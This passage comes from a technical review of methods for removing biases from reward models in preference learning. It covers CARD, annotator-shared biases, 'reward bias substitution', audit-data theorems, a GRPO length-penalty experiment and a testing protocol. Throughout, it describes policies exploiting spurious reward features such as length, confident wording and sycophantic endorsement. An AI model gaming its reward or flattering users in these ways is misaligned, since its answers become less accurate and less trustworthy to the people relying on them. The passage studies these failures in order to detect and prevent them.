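The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, so the code has to describe the whole text, whereas InfoRM's code only needs to predict preferences. The second term keeps the code close to a learned distribution that may vary with the bias label. The third, HSIC, measures dependence between $z_{\mathrm{free}}$ and the label, including nonlinear dependence. In theory, this term is unnecessary with unlimited data, but it improved results in practice. A small reward model then learns from preference pairs using only $z_{\mathrm{free}}$.

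On synthetic data with known hidden variables, the true and recovered variables predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Ng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to limited data and imperfect optimisation.

They also ran two tests on text. In the first, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually accompanied correct answers in the training data, and the strength of this association varied in the test data. In the second, the model classified shoe reviews as positive or negative. All positive training reviews mentioned colour and all negative ones mentioned size, but this pattern was weaker or reversed in the test data. The table gives the lowest accuracy across all test conditions.

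| Reward model | Flattering phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Distribution matching (MMD) | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was the only method that beat random scores on the shoe reviews, but most of that improvement may come from the autoencoder. A reward model that used the entire code, including $z_{\mathrm{bias}}$, had a worst-case accuracy of 55%, compared with 60% for $z_{\mathrm{free}}$ alone. Leaving out $z_{\mathrm{bias}}$ had a larger effect on a separate measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

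The experiments were small-scale, with BERT (2018) as the encoder and GPT-2 (2019) as the decoder. An autoencoder would need a much richer code to reconstruct long answers in detail. The theorem's guarantee also applies only if the learned model matches the true distribution of texts.

### When nearly every annotator shares the bias

InfoRM assumes that a bias predicts preferences too weakly to be kept in a representation of limited size. DIR assumes that the developer can label the bias, and CARD assumes that the data vary enough to separate it from everything else. These assumptions lead to different results for a bias that most annotators share.

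Suppose confident wording predicts the preferred answer in 80% of pairs. At $\beta = 0.1$, InfoRM will keep that cue unless other information in the code already accounts for it. DIR can reduce the reward model's reliance on the cue if the developer labels which answer in each pair sounds more confident, and CARD can do the same if the developer labels how confident each answer sounds. Either method could then also stop the model from rewarding confidence that the evidence justifies.

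Without such labels, only the second theorem of Ng and colleagues offers a way to identify the bias. The developer would need to know which annotator made each choice, and at least one annotator would have to be indifferent to confident wording.

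## Testing whether a correction survives optimisation and reaches other biases

Developers mostly test a corrected reward model on audit data, a fixed set of answers collected in advance. A policy trained on the corrected score writes different answers, and it may stop padding them but start overstating its confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Training still pushes the policy to raise its score after one bias is removed, so it may exploit another bias more heavily than before.

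### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Suppose a reward model adds one point per unit of length and one point per unit of confident wording, though neither feature makes an answer better. In the reference model's answers, both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Language models often hedge by adding qualifications, which make the answer longer, so assume that length and confident wording have a correlation of −0.5.

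If the features follow a normal distribution, the optimal policy is easy to compute. The reference model's density is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}y^\top\Sigma^{-1}y)$, where $y$ contains the two features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. The optimal policy multiplies this by $\exp(w^\top y/\beta)$, where $w$ contains the reward model's weights. Completing the square gives a normal distribution with the same covariance and a new mean:

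$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[y] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\, w$$

With $\beta = 1$ and both weights at 1, each feature shifts by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The table shows what happens when a developer removes half or all of the length bonus.

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Without the length bonus, confidence rises twice as far. The length bonus had partly cancelled the confidence bonus by favouring long answers, which tend to be hedged. The reward model has not acquired a new bias, since its weight on confidence is 1 in every row. Even halving the length weight, which returns length exactly to the reference model's level, raises confidence from 0.5 to 0.75.

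If the correlation were +0.5 instead, removing the length bonus would lower the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.0. The effect of the correction therefore depends on how the features are correlated in the reference model's answers.

### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the optimal policy for the original score with the optimal policy for the corrected score. They check whether the average true quality of the answers has changed, and whether the average of any other spurious feature has changed, counting only features the developer has listed.

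| True quality | Other listed features unchanged | Another listed feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The example above is a neutral substitution because confidence changes and quality does not. The definition counts changes in either direction, so the positive correlation also produces a substitution, even though the policy becomes less confident after the correction and exploits the confidence bonus less. The direction of each change therefore matters as much as the label.

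Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too strong or because it removes something informative. A developer can try to distinguish these causes by applying the correction at several strengths. If, for example, a policy's answers win 50% of comparisons without the correction, 54% at half strength and 46% at full strength, the correction was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the correction has probably removed something informative, and weakening it will not help. That last inference is not certain, because quality can also fall at every strength when an irrelevant feature happens to correlate with quality in the reference model's answers.

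The outcome may also depend on the data used to fit the correction. In one of their simulations, the reward first falls and then rises with length, so the slope of a straight-line fit depends on which lengths are in the data. When the average length in the data rose from 1.5 standard deviations below the reference model's average to that average, the fitted slope changed from −1.4 to 1.0, and the outcome changed from success with side effects to harmful substitution.

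### Why audit data cannot settle the outcome

The first of two theorems states that no score computed on audit data alone can always distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the reward model, the correction and the audit data. The original score is length plus confidence plus quality, and the correction removes length.
2. Let a benchmark use everything about the audit answers, including both scores, all the features and even the true quality. None of this depends on the reference model, so the benchmark gives the same result whichever reference model the developer later trains.
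3. Choose reference models that differ in how length correlates with confidence and quality. At $\beta = 1$, removing the length bonus changes average confidence by minus its correlation with length, and average quality by minus its correlation with length.

The table shows a version of this construction in which confidence rises under substitution.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
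|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has identical benchmark results. Adding more answers or testing more features would not change this, because they would still be independent of the reference model.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that the audit answers differ from the reference model's. If they come from the reference model and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can imitate the optimal policy by weighting each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this amounts to evaluating the policy and becomes unreliable when the policy favours answers the reference model rarely produces.

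In the length and confidence example, where the score has a variance of 1, $n$ weighted answers are equivalent to about $n\,e^{-1/\beta^2}$ unweighted ones. A thousand weighted answers are equivalent to about 370 unweighted ones at $\beta = 1$, and a million are equivalent to less than one at $\beta = 0.25$.

Benchmarks that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. A correction that shrinks the scores, as Fein and colleagues' hedging probe did, acts like a stronger KL penalty. If a policy then exploits a bias less, that might be only because training changed it less overall.

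### How well benchmark scores predict policy quality

Lamparth and colleagues review several earlier experiments on how often benchmarks mislead in practice. In the most systematic of these, Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. For every policy, they then used each of the other reward models as the gold reward and measured how far the policy fell short of the best it could have done.

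Accuracy on RewardBench predicted this shortfall fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce substantially different policies. Adding more answers per prompt to the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05. The ten reward models probably differed more in quality than leading models do, which would make them easier to rank.

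Two other experiments show how a benchmark can miss differences between good reward models:

- Hamish Ivison and colleagues (2024) used four reward models to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. But the averages were within 1.2 points of each other, each came from a single run, and the researchers used a lower KL coefficient for the larger reward models.
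- Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) gave a reward model extra training on contrasting instructions, which changed its accuracy by at most one point. Human raters nevertheless found the resulting policy's answers more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%. This was also a single run.

Benchmarks are therefore useful for ruling out poor reward models, but much less useful for confirming a correction, which often changes accuracy by only a point or two. RewardBench 2 also found that high scores may not lead to good PPO results when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. This fits the theorem, in which only the reference model varies.

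### What measuring the policy's answers adds

Under the second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the other listed features in both policies' answers. This follows almost directly, because those quantities define the outcomes. The theorem also applies to DPO, since the developer needs only the policies' answers from before and after the correction.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to satisfy. The developer has to list the features to track and decide which of them are irrelevant to quality, and preference data cannot confirm either choice. A policy may also start exploiting an unlisted feature, so the test can show at most that no substitution occurred among the listed ones.

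The developer also needs a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model, because an AI judge with the same biases would rate the exploits highly too. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they test only part of what makes an answer good.

The theorem covers only averages, so it does not account for a correction that makes half the answers more confident and the other half less so. It also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is only roughly true of features such as exclamation marks, since a very short answer has little room for them. The theory describes fully optimised policies, but real training stops earlier.

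Averages from finite samples are never exactly equal, so Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting a change only if it exceeds its margin of error. If a developer tests ten independent features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk because they consider a missed substitution worse. A change within the margin may still be real, particularly in a small experiment.

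### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. Each run lasted 600 steps, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

They then tested the policies on several tasks, including MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On TriviaQA's open-ended questions, the policy stated its answer and the probability that it was right. To test for sycophancy, they questioned the policy's correct answers and counted how often it switched to a wrong one.

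| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the strongest penalty, the policy was wrong more often, slightly more confident, and worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as the lower AUC shows. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty must have caused them. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

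Lamparth and colleagues classify this as a harmful substitution of confidence for length. The explanation is plausible because Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model penalises hedged answers, and dropping hedges also reduces the length penalty.

But most of the deterioration was in accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The researchers did not directly test whether the policy relied more on the reward for confidence, and they did not count refusals. The label also depends on which measure is used as a proxy for true quality, since the substitution would be neutral if judged by MMLU.

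The strongest penalty, 8, was also excessive. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to correct, but the penalty of 8 made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. With a penalty of 4, answers stayed close to their starting length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of statistical significance. The evidence of harm is therefore stronger for the heavy penalty than for the moderate one.

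The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the strongest penalty is 29% to 52%, and all the results come from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Miao and colleagues applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to three other models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the policies' win rates still fell late in training. The remaining problem was excessive refusals, which the penalty did not target. They showed this only through examples and did not measure whether refusals were more common than in policies trained without a penalty.

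### Length and sycophancy

A length correction could also affect sycophancy, but the direction is hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. If that pattern holds during policy training, a length penalty might encourage endorsement.

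However, the result depends on the measure of sycophancy. When measured by the models' separate verdicts on who was at fault, sycophancy had no reliable association with length. The two measures agreed on only 72% of the answers.

Beigi and colleagues found, by contrast, that a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other, and that a detector trained on one also detected the other. When biases are linked in this way, correcting one might reduce both. Developers should therefore measure a correction's effect on other biases without assuming that it will be harmful.

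### Length corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length. Huang and colleagues fit a curve to the average score at each length and subtract it. Fein and colleagues use a probe to find a direction in the reward model's activations, which they then remove. The comparison is not independent, because Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and Mykel Kochenderfer worked on the re-test and had also developed the probe.

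They generated 64 answers per prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and had five reward models each select the best. They fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another. On AlpacaEval, the fitted curve reduced the average correlation between length and score across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value, almost eliminating the bias by that measure.

However, best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and the average correlation within prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The table shows the correlations within prompts and the length-controlled win rates against answers selected with the original scores.

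| Reward model | Correlation: original | Correlation: curve | Correlation: probe | Win rate: curve | Win rate: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

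Subtracting the fitted curve made all three Skywork models switch from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. But on GSM8K maths problems, it left all five reward models favouring longer answers, possibly because harder problems tend to have longer solutions with lower scores. The fitted curve would then slope downward, and subtracting it would add a bonus for length.

The effects on answer quality were mostly small. The curve lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the probe raised DeBERTa's from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points.

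The probe had an advantage in this test because the researchers built it from long and short answers to the same prompt, whereas the curve pools all prompts. They also used the curve at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues had suggested adjusting it. Still, the probe caused the largest loss in the table, lowering AllenAI-Llama-8B's win rate to 46.2% even though it brought the correlation close to zero.

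A straightforward improvement is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before estimating the length bonus, so that differences between prompts do not affect the estimate. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this for corrections in general, but it would not prevent substitution. Their best-of-N test could not detect substitution because length was the only feature they measured, so they cannot say whether the losses were due to substitution or overcorrection.

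### What 30 published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reports enough evidence to establish success by their definition:

- Five show quality falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the fitted curve and the probe, the evidence comes from the re-tests.
- Twelve report better quality in the policy's answers but do not track a stated list of other biases.
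- The remaining 13 do not measure the quality of the policy's answers at all.

Missing evidence does not mean that the corrections failed, and the 12 that improved quality may well be useful even if they had side effects. No one measured the policy's expressed confidence for any of the 30. This omission is serious for length corrections because reward models tend to penalise hedges, and shorter answers have less room for them.

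### A protocol for testing a correction

A developer can apply these findings in six steps:

1. List the biases to track and hold some of them out. For example, design the correction with data on length and formatting, and leave hedging and sycophancy for the final test. Nobody should use the held-out biases to choose training examples, the correction's strength or the checkpoint.
2. Choose at least two reference models from different families, and compare the original and corrected reward models on each.
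3. Run best-of-N selection first. It is cheap because every reward model can score the same candidates.
4. Train policies for a short time with several random seeds, since a trained policy can learn to write answers that best-of-N would never find.
5. Measure length, confidence, sycophancy, correctness and the held-out biases in the resulting answers. Also report the standard deviation of the reward scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction.
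6. If quality falls, repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction.

The first step goes beyond what Lamparth and colleagues prescribe. It separates two questions that developers often merge: whether a correction makes other biases worse, and whether it reduces them. HARVE, for example, helped far more with the flaws used to design it than with others. An automated search for biases can add unexpected features to the list, but the developer still has to measure them in the policy's answers.

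A developer who measures a policy's average confidence should also check whether its stated confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because average confidence should fall if the policy becomes less accurate. The sycophancy test should include both right and wrong suggestions from the user, as it should for reward models.

If the correction halves the standard deviation of the scores, the developer can repeat the comparison with half the KL coefficient. If the drop in flattery then disappears, it was probably due to weaker optimisation. This adjustment is less precise with algorithms that rescale rewards during training, such as GRPO, so the developer should also record the spread of the scores during training.

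The full protocol requires 16 training runs, one for each combination of two reference models, two reward models and four seeds. With 1,000 test questions and an accuracy near 56%, the margin of error for the difference between two policies is about 4 points, before accounting for variation between seeds. In the GRPO experiment, variation between seeds added so much uncertainty that more questions alone would have helped little. A developer with a limited budget should therefore run more seeds before adding more questions.
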